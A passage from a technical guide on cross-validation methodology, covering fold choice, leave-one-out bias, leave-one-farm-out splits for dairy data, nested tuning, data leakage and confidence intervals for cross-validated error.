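| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 5-fold | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 2-fold | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| Ten random splits, 10% hidden | 2.46 | 2.46 | 1.50 | 1.47 |

The differences between 5-fold, 10-fold and leave-one-out are too small to matter in practice, but replacing 10-fold with ten random splits makes the estimate substantially worse. These results come from one smooth, stable method on independent simulated data, so they are weaker evidence about unstable methods such as decision trees.

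#### What the older simulations showed

The belief that leave-one-out is highly variable also rests on experiments, but many of them compared it with the bootstrap instead of k-fold. The bootstrap draws n records with replacement, fits the model to them and tests it on the records not drawn. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) described cross-validation as nearly unbiased but sometimes highly variable, and found that a bootstrap method did substantially better in 24 simulations. Kohavi's review describes three more studies in which leave-one-out varied more than a bootstrap method.

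The bootstrap's lower variance can come with a serious bias. One popular version, the .632 bootstrap, adds 0.632 times the accuracy on the records left out of the bootstrap sample to 0.368 times the accuracy on the training data. Kohavi points out that when labels are random, a model that memorizes its training data scores 100% on that data and 50% on new records. The formula estimates its accuracy at 68.4% instead of 50%.

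Direct comparisons of leave-one-out with k-fold have given mixed results. According to Kohavi's review, Weiss found in 1991 that 2-fold, with the classes balanced across folds, was better than leave-one-out for nearest-neighbour classifiers. In 1992 Breiman and Spector found that leave-one-out gave error estimates with low bias and low overall error, while 2-fold and 5-fold did worse for models with many features. They still preferred 10-fold for choosing between models, and Kohavi also recommended it for this, even when there is enough computing power for more folds. When choosing a model, a bias that affects all the candidates equally does no harm.

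Kohavi's own theory is consistent with O'Connell and Speiser's main point. He showed that the variance of a stable method's score doesn't depend on the number of folds, and he reported almost no change in his experiments.

The textbook claim is true for some unstable rules. Suppose a rule always predicts the more common class in its training data, and it is applied to 100 records from a population in which two classes are equally common. Its true accuracy is 50%. About 8% of such samples contain exactly 50 records of each class. Leaving out any record then makes its class the minority, so the rule always predicts the other class and scores 0%. In the remaining samples the score averages about 54%. Leave-one-out is therefore right on average, but its standard deviation is 15 points, compared with about 6 for 2-fold. The rule violates the condition on sampling variance because leaving out one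 record can reverse all of its predictions.

### Leaving out one record shifts the training average

Kohavi found the same failure in the iris dataset, which has 50 flowers from each of three species. Always predicting the most common species should be right a third of the time, but its leave-one-out accuracy is 0%. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) attributes such failures to the mix of classes in the test fold, since a fold with a single record contains only one class.

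Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) show in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that a milder form of the problem affects ordinary models. If N records have an average outcome μ, leaving out record j, with outcome y_j, changes the training average to (μN − y_j)/(N − 1). The training average is therefore slightly lower when the left-out outcome is high and slightly higher when it is low, an effect they call distributional bias.

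Suppose 20 of 100 cows have ketosis and an analyst uses leave-one-out cross-validation. When the analyst leaves out a sick cow, 19 of the other 99 are sick, or 19.2%. When the analyst leaves out a healthy cow, 20 of the other 99 are sick, or 20.2%. A model that only predicts the training rate therefore gives every sick cow a lower score than every healthy one. Its AUC, computed from the pooled predictions, is 0 instead of the 0.5 expected from an uninformative model.

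Most real models also lean towards the training average, especially when the features are weak. Austin and colleagues generated random features and labels, so a fair test would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. With leave-one-out, a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients averaged 0.23, while a random forest and a nearest-neighbour model averaged 0.48. Holding out more records at a time weakens the bias but doesn't remove it. The artificial model that best exploits the bias, by predicting the negative of the training average, still had an AUC of 0.55 when they held out 100 records at a time from a total of 250 to 300.

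Their remedy is to drop one randomly chosen training record of the class opposite to the test record's in each fit. In the ketosis example, every model then trains on 98 cows, of which 19 are sick, whichever cow is in the test set. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUC of the penalized logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Several datasets had an AUC of 0 under ordinary leave-one-out, and none was below 0.4 after the correction. The AUC of four published medical models rose by only 0.005 to 0.021. Models that already predict well gain little because they depend less on the training average.

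R² has the same problem. A model that always predicts the training average has a leave-one-out R² of 1 − (n/(n − 1))², which is −0.02 for 100 records, −0.19 for 12 and −1.25 for 3, as in the earlier three-cow example. The analyst can avoid this by replacing the overall average in the R² formula with the average of each record's training set, which gives this model an R² of exactly 0. The average squared error needs no correction, because its expected value for this model is σ²(1 + 1/(n − 1)), the correct value for a model trained on n − 1 records.

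### Pooled or averaged AUC, and stratified folds

Pooling predictions across folds can distort AUC in k-fold cross-validation. Suppose one fold's model scores its sick cow 0.4 and its healthy cow 0.3, while a second fold's model scores its sick cow 0.2 and its healthy cow 0.1. Both models rank their own cows correctly, so the average AUC is 1. In the pooled predictions, the healthy cow from the first fold outranks the sick cow from the second, so only three of the four sick-healthy pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75.

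Computing the AUC in each fold and averaging avoids this, but it ignores pairs of cows in different folds. With 20 sick cows and 80 healthy ones, there are 1,600 sick-healthy pairs. Five-fold cross-validation compares 320 of them, and ten-fold only 160. O'Connell and Speiser prove that this adds split noise, which grows with the number of folds and is worse for rare outcomes, so more folds do not always lower the variance of the AUC. In their simulation with 250 records, the variance was about 1% lower with five folds than with ten.

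One alternative is paired k-fold, which splits the sick and healthy cows into five folds each and holds out one sick fold and one healthy fold at a time. Its 25 fits compare all 1,600 sick-healthy pairs, and each comparison uses scores from a single model. The extreme version, leave-pair-out, holds out one sick and one healthy cow at a time and would take 1,600 fits.

Averaging by fold also requires both classes in every fold, which is a reason to stratify, so that each fold has about the same class proportions as the whole dataset. In Kohavi's experiments, stratification also reduced the pessimistic bias that comes from using few folds. It raised the estimated accuracy by 7% with two folds on a soybean dataset, and by 1.9% with five folds on the vehicle dataset. For a numerical outcome such as ketone concentration, the analyst can sort the cows by value and assign them to the folds in turn.

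Stratification removes distributional bias only when the proportions are exactly equal. Austin and colleagues held out five records at a time from random data and stratified as closely as they could. When 20% of the records were positive, each test set could contain exactly one positive record, and the AUC averaged 0.50. With 10% or 30% positive, exact balance was impossible, and the AUC fell below 0.45. Stratified folds also can't be used to estimate how a model would perform on a farm where ketosis is much more or less common, because every fold has the same rate.

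### Choosing k with 12 farms

If the model will be used on new farms, the relevant sample size is 12, the number of farms. O'Connell and Speiser's theory can extend to this case if each farm counts as one observation whose loss is the average over its cows. The farms would have to be independent draws from one population and contribute equal amounts of data. O'Connell and Speiser's comparison of fold counts is a large-sample result, though, so it's worth checking whether it holds with 12 farms.

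A simple case allows an exact calculation. Suppose each farm contributes a single number from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the model predicts the average of its training farms. The variance of the k-fold estimate of its squared error is then

$$\frac{2}{n^2}\left[n - k + \frac{k^4}{(k-1)^3}\right]$$

with n = 12. The table gives the standard deviation from this formula. The last column uses the regression formula for a less simple model, which has to estimate four coefficients from farm-level features such as herd size or average yield.

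| Scheme | Farms in each fit | Possible sets of folds | Standard deviation of the estimate | Expected error, average only | Expected error, four farm-level features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | 12 | – | – | 1.083 | 1.571 |
| Leave-one-farm-out | 11 | 1 | 0.465 | 1.091 | 1.667 |
| 4-fold by farm | 9 | 15,400 | 0.493 | 1.111 | 2.000 |
| 3-fold by farm | 8 | 5,775 | 0.515 | 1.125 | 2.333 |

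Leave-one-farm-out has the lowest bias and the lowest variance in this example. For the model with four farm-level features, leave-one-farm-out overstates the final error by 6%, 4-fold by 27% and 3-fold by 48%. Repeating 4-fold with new folds would remove the noise from the choice of split, but each model would still train on only 9 farms. Leave-one-farm-out has only one possible set of folds, so nobody can improve the score by trying different random seeds.

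The standard deviation is large in every row, at more than 40% of the expected error for the simple model. Having only 12 farms causes far more uncertainty than the choice between 3, 4 and 12 folds.

The main reason to prefer 3-fold or 4-fold is to save computing time, for example when each fit includes a long search for tuning settings. The analyst can still report a score for each farm by separating the predictions by farm.

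#### Farms of unequal size

Real farms differ in size. Suppose one farm supplies 400 of the 1,200 records and the other 11 share the remaining 800. The model trains on 800 records when the analyst holds out the large farm, and on about 1,127 when the analyst holds out a small one. The smaller training set alone may make the score on the large farm worse. Unequal farm sizes also violate the condition in O'Connell and Speiser's theory that all training sets are the same size.

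The error estimate also depends on the averaging method. If the mean squared error is 4 on the large farm and 7 on each of the others, the average over records is 6 and the average over farms is 6.75. The average over farms suits a company that wants to know how the model will do on a typical new farm, while the average over records suits a laboratory that will process samples from many farms with a similar mix of sizes.

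If the analyst uses four folds, the large farm should have one to itself. The other 11 farms can fill the remaining three, with about 220 to 290 records per fold. Random assignment would usually put the large farm with two others, leaving only about 655 records for training when that fold is held out.

#### Rare outcomes

Suppose 30 of the 300 cows have ketosis. Even if every farm had the same 10% risk, a farm with 25 cows would have about a 7% chance of no cases, and the chance that at least one of the 12 farms has none would be about 59%. AUC is undefined for a farm with no cases, and for a farm with two cases, a single cow can change it drastically.

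Pooling the scores from all the farms would bring back distributional bias, more strongly than with single records. If 10 of the 30 sick cows are on one farm, holding out that farm leaves 20 sick cows among the 275 in training, or 7.3%. Holding out a farm with no cases leaves 30 of 275, or 10.9%. The model will therefore tend to give lower scores to cows on the farm with the most disease, although a real new farm would have no effect on the training rate.

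A better method than pooling the scores is to compare every sick cow with every healthy cow on the same farm, then divide the number of correctly ordered pairs across all farms by the total number of pairs. Farms without cases contribute no pairs, and the analyst never compares scores from different models. The farm with 10 sick and 15 healthy cows contributes 150 pairs, while a farm with 2 sick and 23 healthy cows contributes 46, so farms with more disease count for more. The result measures how well the model ranks cows within a farm, which is what a vet visiting one farm needs.

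Alternatively, the analyst can use 4-fold cross-validation by farm and group the farms so that each fold has seven or eight sick cows. Exact balance is often impossible because a farm can't be split between folds. Each fold's AUC also compares cows on different farms, so it measures something slightly different from an AUC within one farm. The Brier score, an overall measure, doesn't require pairs of sick and healthy cows, so it works with leave-one-farm-out even on farms without cases.

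### Recommendations by dataset size

The relevant size is the number of independent groups, such as cows or farms, of the kind that will be new when the model is used. The boundaries in the table are rough, and a model with many features needs more folds than a simple one.

| Independent groups | Recommended split | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 30 | Leave-one-group-out | Each group is a large share of the training data |
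| About 30 to a few hundred | 10-fold by group, repeated about five times; 5-fold for AUC with a rare outcome | Low bias, and repeats remove most of the split noise |
| A few hundred to several thousand | 5-fold or 10-fold by group, once | Bias and split noise are usually both small |
| About 10,000 or more | One holdout of at least 1,600 groups | The standard error is about 1 point at 80% accuracy |

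If each group has only one record, leave-one-group-out is the same as leave-one-out. It is then safe for estimating the average squared error or the Brier score, but not a pooled AUC or an ordinary R², unless the analyst corrects for the shift in the training average caused by leaving out each record.

If a model trained on the dairy data is meant for new farms, its main score is the average error over farms under leave-one-farm-out, reported with each farm's own score. If it is meant for new cows on the same 12 farms, the five-fold split by cow described earlier is enough, because there are 300 cows. If ketosis is rare, the analyst should also spread the sick cows evenly across the folds.

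## Preparing and tuning a model without using the test data

The splits described so far test a fixed way of fitting a model. In practice, the analyst still has to choose settings, or hyperparameters, such as the number of features, the depth of the decision trees or the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. Tuning means trying several settings and keeping the one that scores best. The features may also need preparation, such as scaling them or filling in missing values. If any of these steps uses the test records, information from them can leak into the model and make its score too optimistic.

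### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose an analyst compares two settings that both have a true accuracy of 80%. The test set is small, so each measured accuracy is 76% or 84% with equal chance, independently of the other. At least one setting scores 84% three times out of four, so the higher score averages (3 × 84 + 76)/4 = 82%. Whichever setting the analyst picks will still be right only 80% of the time.

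The gap between the best score and true performance grows with the number of settings compared. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the highest score among 10 equally good settings is on average 1.54s above their true performance, and the highest among 100 is 2.51s above it. With 100 independent test records and 80% accuracy, s is 4 percentage points.

Settings tested on the same records have correlated scores, because some cows are hard to classify whatever the setting. This correlation shrinks the gap, so the formula uses s√(1 − ρ) in place of s when every pair of scores has correlation ρ.

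| Equally good settings tried | Average best score, independent scores | Average best score, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 84.7% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 82.4% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 83.2% |

The gap also depends on the number of independent test groups. In the earlier example, where each of 12 farms contributes one number, the leave-one-farm-out estimate of the error had an expected value of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 0.465. If 20 equally good settings had estimates this variable, with a correlation of 0.9 between settings, the lowest estimate would be about 0.27 too low on average, or a quarter of the true error.

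In practice, some settings are better than others, so part of the top-scoring setting's lead is usually real. The analyst can find out how much only by testing that setting on data that was not used to choose it.

Analysts can also tune a model without noticing. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that trying preparation steps by hand is a form of tuning, and that people often fail to report it or allow for it. An analyst who tries each of three ways of filling in missing values with each of two ways of correcting the spectra has compared six settings.

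### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses one set of folds to choose the settings and another to score the result. For a model that will serve new farms, with 20 candidate settings and four inner folds, it works like this on the dairy data:

1. Set aside one farm as the outer test set.
2. Divide the other 11 farms into four inner folds, three with three farms and one with two.
3. For each of the 20 settings, fit the model four times, leaving out a different inner fold each time, and average the error on the farms left out. This takes 80 fits.
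4. Choose the setting with the lowest average error and refit the model with it on all 11 farms. This is the 81st fit.
5. Predict the outcomes for the farm from step 1 and record the error.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with each of the other farms as the outer test set.

The whole procedure takes 12 × (4 × 20 + 1) = 972 fits. The winning inner score in step 4 is still too optimistic, but the analyst doesn't report it. The analyst reports the average of the 12 errors from step 5, each from a farm that had no influence on the choice of setting.

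*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) emphasizes that the inner folds have to cover every decision that depends on the data. If the analyst also uses the data to choose the features or the threshold for calling a cow ketotic, those choices belong in steps 2 to 4.

To build the final model, the analyst repeats steps 2 to 4 on all 12 farms, which takes another 81 fits. As in ordinary cross-validation, the score estimates the performance of the procedure, which now includes tuning, rather than that of the final model.

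The chosen settings may differ across the 12 rounds. This does not invalidate the score, but it shows how stable the choice is. In an example in *bioLeak* (2026), which describes a software package for detecting leakage, the penalties chosen in the three outer folds were 0.93, 0.84 and 0.003. The data contained no real signal, so these choices were based only on noise.

### Why the inner folds need the same groups as the outer ones

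An analyst can easily hold out whole farms in the outer loop but let the software split the remaining records at random for tuning. The outer score is still a valid estimate of performance on new farms, but the random splits may lead the analyst to choose a bad model.

The four-part ketone example shows how. Suppose the analyst is choosing between a rigid setting that learns only s(x) and the flexible, cow-matching model. Assume the flexible model recovers the matched cow's effects exactly, and matches a cow to herself if she is in the training data, or otherwise to a cow from the same farm if there is one. The table shows the R² that each kind of inner fold would give.

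| Setting | Random inner folds | Inner folds by cow | Inner folds by farm | True value on a new farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Flexible | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With random inner folds, the analyst chooses the flexible setting because it can memorize cows and farms. Inner folds by cow lead to the same mistake, since the training data still include other cows from the same farms. Only with inner folds by farm does the analyst choose the rigid setting, which is better for new farms. An outer loop by farm would give the correct score of −0.2 for the flexible model, but the analyst would have missed the rigid model, which scores 0.3.

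#### Body weight from milk

In *Validation of Dairy Cow Bodyweight Prediction Using Traits Easily Recorded*, Tedde, Grelet and colleagues (2021) predicted the weight of Holstein cows from milk spectra, milk yield, days since calving and number of calvings, using 1,849 records from 360 cows in nine herds. Their method, partial least squares regression, condenses many features into a few combined factors.

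When records were split into folds without regard to herd, the lowest errors were 46 to 47 kilograms, from models with 141 to 282 features. Tedde and colleagues suspected overfitting, so they shortlisted 78 feature sets and tested them by repeatedly holding out whole herds. They used the results to choose the number of factors and the best feature sets. They then tested the six final models, which had 5 to 62 features, on 4,067 records from an Australian herd. The table gives the root mean squared errors in kilograms.

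| Features in the model | Folds ignoring herd | Whole herds held out | Australian herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 47 | 53 | 130 |
| 20 | 48 | 52 | 116 |
| 8 | 49 | 53 | 52 |
| 11 | 49 | 52 | 52 |
| 7 | 50 | 55 | 56 |
| 5 | 51 | 56 | 101 |

The two models that looked best when the folds ignored herds performed worst in Australia. Holding out whole herds was a better guide but still unreliable, because the models with 11 and 20 features tied with an error of 52 kilograms, and only the 11-feature model stayed that accurate in Australia. The three models that failed there did worse than a model without any spectra, which had an error of 70 kilograms. Tedde and colleagues suggest that the Australian spectra may partly explain the failures, because the team could only approximately adjust them to match the European instruments.

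The errors for held-out herds are probably a little too low because the procedure was not fully nested. Tedde and colleagues ranked the features using all nine herds, so the held-out herds influenced the choice of features. They also removed records that a preliminary model predicted very badly, which took difficult cases out of the test folds. They then concentrated on the three models that did best in Australia, so the errors of 52 to 56 kilograms for those models were selected as the best of several.

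#### Maize yields and other comparisons

Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, compared six kinds of cross-validation fold for tuning a model. They trained random forests to predict maize yields from 37 climate features. The yields came from a crop simulation, so the link between climate and yield was the same everywhere. They held out the last six years and two regions, then used nested cross-validation with each kind of fold on the remaining data to tune the model and select up to 20 features.

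On the unseen years and regions, the median R² was 0.42 when the inner folds were blocks of years or clusters of similar climates, and 0.37 when they were random. Blocking the inner folds does not always help, since folds made from geographic clusters gave much worse models, possibly in part because of the 20-feature limit. An untuned model with all 37 features scored 0.40, so tuning with random folds was worse than not tuning. Cross-validation with random folds had estimated this untuned model's R² at 0.82.

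The benefit of tuning with blocked folds instead of random ones can also be tiny. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025), in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, predicted where a wild gentian grows in Norway and Sweden. Tuning with random folds gave an average AUC of 0.732, compared with 0.739 to 0.740 for the best blocked folds.

Preparing the data can also leak information between inner folds. Correa, Tavakoli and colleagues (2025), in *Overfitting due to data leakage in soil sensor calibration*, used readings from a sensor pulled through the soil to predict soil properties at 159 points in a German field. The sensor rarely passed over those points, so they estimated its reading at each point from nearby readings. When they made these estimates for all the inner folds together, R² on separately prepared outer folds was 0.83 for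 nitrogen, 0.78 for organic carbon and 0.46 for acidity. When they prepared every fold separately, the values rose to 0.91, 0.87 and 0.55. Part of that gain may have come from preparing the training and test data in the same way.

### Which kinds of leakage raise the score most

Textbooks often warn against scaling the features before splitting the data. Scaling usually means subtracting a feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the analyst computes the average and standard deviation from all the records, the test records influence the training data. The analyst should instead compute them from the training records in each fold and use those same values to scale the test records.

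In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effects of this and other mistakes using 2,047 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and a median of about 1,900 records. For each mistake, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation with and without the mistake and compared the AUCs.

| Mistake | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the features using all the data | 0.000 |
| Condensing the features using all the data (principal component analysis) | +0.001 |
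| Scaling, encoding and condensing in sequence, using all the data | −0.007 |
| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome in all the data | +0.021 |
| Choosing the best of 10 settings by test score | +0.040 |
| Choosing the best of 10 random seeds by test score | +0.045 |

Even with only 50 records, scaling on all the data raised the AUC by no more than 0.005 on average. Scaling uses only the features, and one test record barely changes a feature's average. The serious mistakes come from using the test outcomes, either directly or through the test score.

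Not all of the 0.040 for settings is selection optimism, because Roth compared the winner with a randomly chosen setting, and some settings really are better. Roth estimates that about 90% of the 0.040 is noise at the median dataset size. With 10,000 records or more, the gain is still 0.035 to 0.039, but Roth attributes most of that to real differences between algorithms. The measure is also imperfect, because with only one setting to choose from, the difference should have been zero but was −0.021.

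The figure for seeds is less certain. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, such as which records each tree in a random forest uses. A second experiment by Roth found a gain of only 0.016 from choosing the best of 10 seeds for random forests, and no gain for logistic regression, whose fit does not depend on the seed. The gain from choosing seeds nearly disappeared with 5,000 or more records.

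Choosing a performance measure after seeing the results is another form of selection. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets using six common measures, and on 31% of the datasets, which method performed better depended on the measure. The analyst should therefore pick the main measure before running any comparison.

Correa and colleagues reported a much larger effect of condensing the features before splitting the data. Their R² for soil nitrogen was 0.91 when they condensed the features to 15 components using all the data, and −0.34 when they did so within each training fold. However, R² was 0.94 when they tuned the number of components without leakage, so the difference between 0.91 and −0.34 is poor evidence of how much the leakage raised R².

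Roth's ranking is not enough to determine what matters most for livestock data, because most of the datasets treated records as independent. Roth tested the effect of splitting groups on only one dataset, a set of advertisement clicks, and found an effect of about 0.01. In the earlier voice study with shuffled diagnoses, a random split overstated the AUC by about 0.45, ten times the largest change in the table.

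Scaling on all the data probably does little harm on the dairy data either. If one of 12 equal farms has an average one standard deviation above that of the other 11, including it shifts the overall average by only a twelfth of a standard deviation. Scaling within each training fold takes almost no extra work, though, so there is no reason to skip it.

### Selecting features and copying records before the split

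Feature selection is riskier than scaling because it usually uses the outcomes. Suppose an analyst has 60 cows and 10,000 features, none of which is really related to ketones. Chance correlations with the outcome have a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the largest of 10,000 will be nearly 0.5. If the analyst picks the 20 strongest features using all 60 cows, those features are related to the outcome in the test cows too. A model using them will appear to predict the test cows but will fail on new ones. To avoid this, the analyst has to repeat the selection within each training set.

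Roth found that selecting features before splitting raised the AUC by only 0.001 on average in datasets with more records than features. In datasets with more than one feature for every ten records, the AUC rose by 0.018 on average and by up to 0.10 in individual datasets. Milk spectra datasets often have this many features. With about 1,000 spectral points and 1,200 records, the dairy dataset would have nearly one feature per record, and far more than one per cow. Sasse and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study that claimed 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people and was retracted because its feature selection was prone to leakage.

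Oversampling means copying records from the rarer class until the classes are balanced, so that the model gives that class more weight. It can cause serious leakage. If 120 of the 1,200 records are ketotic, the analyst needs nine copies of each to match the 1,080 healthy ones. After a random ten-fold split of the enlarged dataset, nearly every ketotic test record has an exact copy in the training data, and a flexible model can predict its label from that copy. In Roth's experiments, oversampling raised the AUC by 0.247 with 50 records and 0.069 with 2,000. SMOTE, a method that creates new records by blending similar ones, inflated the AUC by about as much as plain copying.

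If the analyst oversamples before splitting by farm, plain copies stay together because they carry the same farm label, but SMOTE may blend records from two farms. Either method also changes the test farm's disease rate. If half the test records are ketotic instead of 10%, precision and F1 will be much higher than a vet would see in practice. The analyst should therefore split first and oversample only the training records, including in the inner folds of nested cross-validation.

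### When nesting is worth the cost

The number of fits grows quickly with the number of settings. Baygin and colleagues give an example of five settings with four possible values each, which makes 1,024 combinations. With ten outer and five inner folds, a full search takes 51,210 fits, while trying 100 random combinations takes 5,010. They think three inner folds are often enough to rank candidates. *EMFE* (2026), a study of malaria detection in blood cells, used 20 outer folds, three inner folds and 15 search steps, for a total of about 920 fits, and kept each patient's data together in every split.

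On a small dataset, the shortage of groups is often a bigger problem than computing time. Each inner fit on the dairy data trains on only eight or nine farms and is tested on two or three, so the choice of setting is noisy. The smaller training sets may also favour simpler settings than would suit all 12 farms. Leaving out one farm at a time in the inner loop as well would let each inner fit train on ten farms, but it takes 12 × (11 × 20 + 1) = 2,652 fits. Trying more settings makes the choice even noisier, so Baygin and colleagues recommend a modest search on small datasets.

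Tuning may also gain little. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) tuned models in nested cross-validation with blocks of land as folds, and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUC, is at most 1. The chosen setting typically beat the middle one by only 0.02, but it beat the worst by 0.13 for boosted trees and 0.05 for a neural network. So tuning mainly avoided bad settings, and a sensible default would have been nearly as good.

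Nesting is unnecessary if the analyst fixed the whole procedure, including the features, settings, preparation steps and any threshold, before looking at the data. For example, the penalty might come from an earlier study on other farms. Leave-one-farm-out then takes 12 fits instead of 972, and there is no selection optimism to remove. Nesting also adds little if the analyst has a large, representative test set and uses it only once, after making every decision.

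With 12 farms, a fixed model or a nested search over a few settings is therefore usually better than a wide search. However, a fixed model has to stay the same after the analyst sees the test results. If it does badly on farm 7 and the analyst drops a feature and reruns the 12 fits, the new score comes from a model chosen partly for its performance on the test farms.

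## Putting a margin of error on the score

Testing the model on twelve other farms would have given a different score, and a confidence interval estimates how much the score varies from one set of farms to another. A 95% interval is calculated by a method whose intervals should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The actual percentage is the method's coverage.

The usual 95% interval is the average held-out loss plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the n losses divided by √n. This works if the losses are independent. In cross-validated farm data they are not, because the models share training records and many records come from the same farm, and both kinds of dependence make the interval too narrow.

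### Losses that share training data

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani measured the first problem in simulations, where they knew the true error. Each simulated dataset had 90 independent records and 1,000 features, only four of which affected a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, ran ten-fold cross-validation and computed 90% intervals. These intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but they missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the 10% target.

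The cause is covariance between the losses. In k-fold cross-validation with n records, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{a_1 + (m-1)\,a_2 + (n-m)\,a_3}{n}$$

where m = n/k is the number of records in each fold, a₁ is the variance of one record's loss, a₂ is the covariance between the losses of two records in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance between the losses of two records in different folds. The usual standard error leaves out the last two terms. In the example, the true variance was 2.65 times the usual estimate, and √2.65 is about 1.6. Very little covariance is needed for this. With 90 records, an average correlation of 0.018 between losses is enough, because each loss has 89 others to correlate with.

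The analyst can't simply estimate a₂ and a₃ from the results and add the missing terms. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of data. Intuitively, losses that share a common covariance move up or down together, so their spread around their own average does not reveal it. The theorem applies to a single run of cross-validation, so it doesn't rule out methods that use extra fits or make assumptions about the model.

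The shortfall in coverage is smaller when there are more records per feature. For linear regression with 20 features, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani found poor coverage until the dataset had 400 records. With ten records per feature, the intervals still missed about 15% of the time instead of 10%. The problem also occurs with real datasets. In Roth's large comparison, 95% intervals calculated from the spread of five fold scores had only 55% coverage, partly because they used a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2.78, the correct value for five scores.

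### The error of one model and the average error

It should also be clear which error an interval is meant to cover. The cross-validation score estimates the average error of models fitted to other samples better than it estimates the error of the model in hand.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani's proof for linear regression explains why. If the noise is normal and the features are held fixed, the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the fitted values. The final model's true error depends only on the coefficients, while the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals. A lucky sample that produces unusually good coefficients therefore doesn't lower the score. The score from a second dataset with the same features and freshly drawn outcomes would estimate the first model's error just as well as the first dataset's own score does.

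In a simulation with 100 records and 20 features, the correlation between the score and the model's own error was below 1%. A penalty on large coefficients raised the correlation to at most 15%.

An interval for the error of one fitted model has to be wider than an interval for the average error of models fitted by the same procedure. The difference is negligible for simple models with many records per feature, but Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* that it can be substantial for methods such as random forests with many features. A farmer buying one fitted model cares about that model's error, while a researcher comparing fitting procedures usually cares about the average.

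### A remedy that needs many more fits

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani proposed measuring directly how far a cross-validation estimate tends to fall from the error on fresh records. They call their method nested cross-validation, but its inner folds only estimate error and do not choose settings, so it is different from the tuning procedure of the same name. With ten folds it works like this:

1. Split the records into ten folds at random and set one fold aside.
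2. Run nine-fold cross-validation on the other nine folds. The average loss is the inner estimate.
3. Fit the model to all nine folds and average its losses on the fold set aside. This is the outer error.
4. Write down the squared difference between the inner estimate and the outer error. Also write down the variance of the losses in the set-aside fold, divided by the number of records in that fold.
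5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each fold set aside in turn, and then repeat everything with new random folds. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani used 200 random splits.
6. Average the squared differences and subtract the average of the variance terms. The result estimates the mean squared error of the cross-validation estimate. Multiply it by 9/10 to adjust for the full sample size, and take the square root to get the standard error. If this falls outside the range from the usual standard error to √10 times that value, use the nearer limit.
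7. Subtract the ordinary ten-fold score from the average inner estimate and multiply by 1.8 to estimate the training-size bias. Subtract this bias from the average inner estimate to get the centre of the interval, and go 1.645 standard errors either side for a 90% interval.

The subtraction in step 6 is necessary because the outer error comes from very few records. In the 90-record example, each fold has nine. If the error rate is 40%, the average of nine losses has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6/9, or about 0.027, from chance alone. The squared differences should average about 0.034, so subtracting 0.027 leaves 0.007. The standard error is the square root of that, about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 from the usual formula. The procedure needs many repeats because the remainder is a small difference between two noisy averages.

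The table shows how often 90% intervals missed the error of the specific fitted model. The first row comes from a later simulation very similar to the opening example. The last two rows use small samples from real datasets, with the remaining records used to estimate the true error.

| Data | Usual interval missed | Nested interval missed | Width of nested interval relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|
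| Simulated, 90 records, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Simulated, 100 records, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Crime rates, 50 communities, 99 features | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Crop type, 50 records, 174 features | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |

The method is a clear improvement, though it still misses too often in two of the four rows. It also takes about 1,000 times as many fits as ordinary cross-validation. This took about ten seconds for the opening example but would be impractical for a model that takes an hour to train.

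Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing intervals on 19 prediction problems. The three best were nested cross-validation, the corrected resampled t, which takes much less computation, and the conservative z, which estimates the variance by repeatedly splitting the data in half.

Both studies used independent records, and Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani leave dependent data to future work. An analyst could set aside whole farms in step 1, but step 4 would then require the variance between farms in the set-aside fold. Each fold would therefore need at least two farms, and two farms give a very poor estimate of that variance.

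### Counting independent units

For grouped data, the first correction is to count how many independent records the dataset is worth. Suppose there are B records per farm and the losses within a farm have a correlation of ρ, so that a share ρ of the variation in loss lies between farms. The variance of the average loss is then larger than for independent records by a factor called the design effect:

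$$1 + \rho\,(B-1)$$

The dairy dataset has 100 records per farm. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 99 = 30.7, and the 1,200 records carry about as much information as 1,200/30.7, or 39, independent ones.

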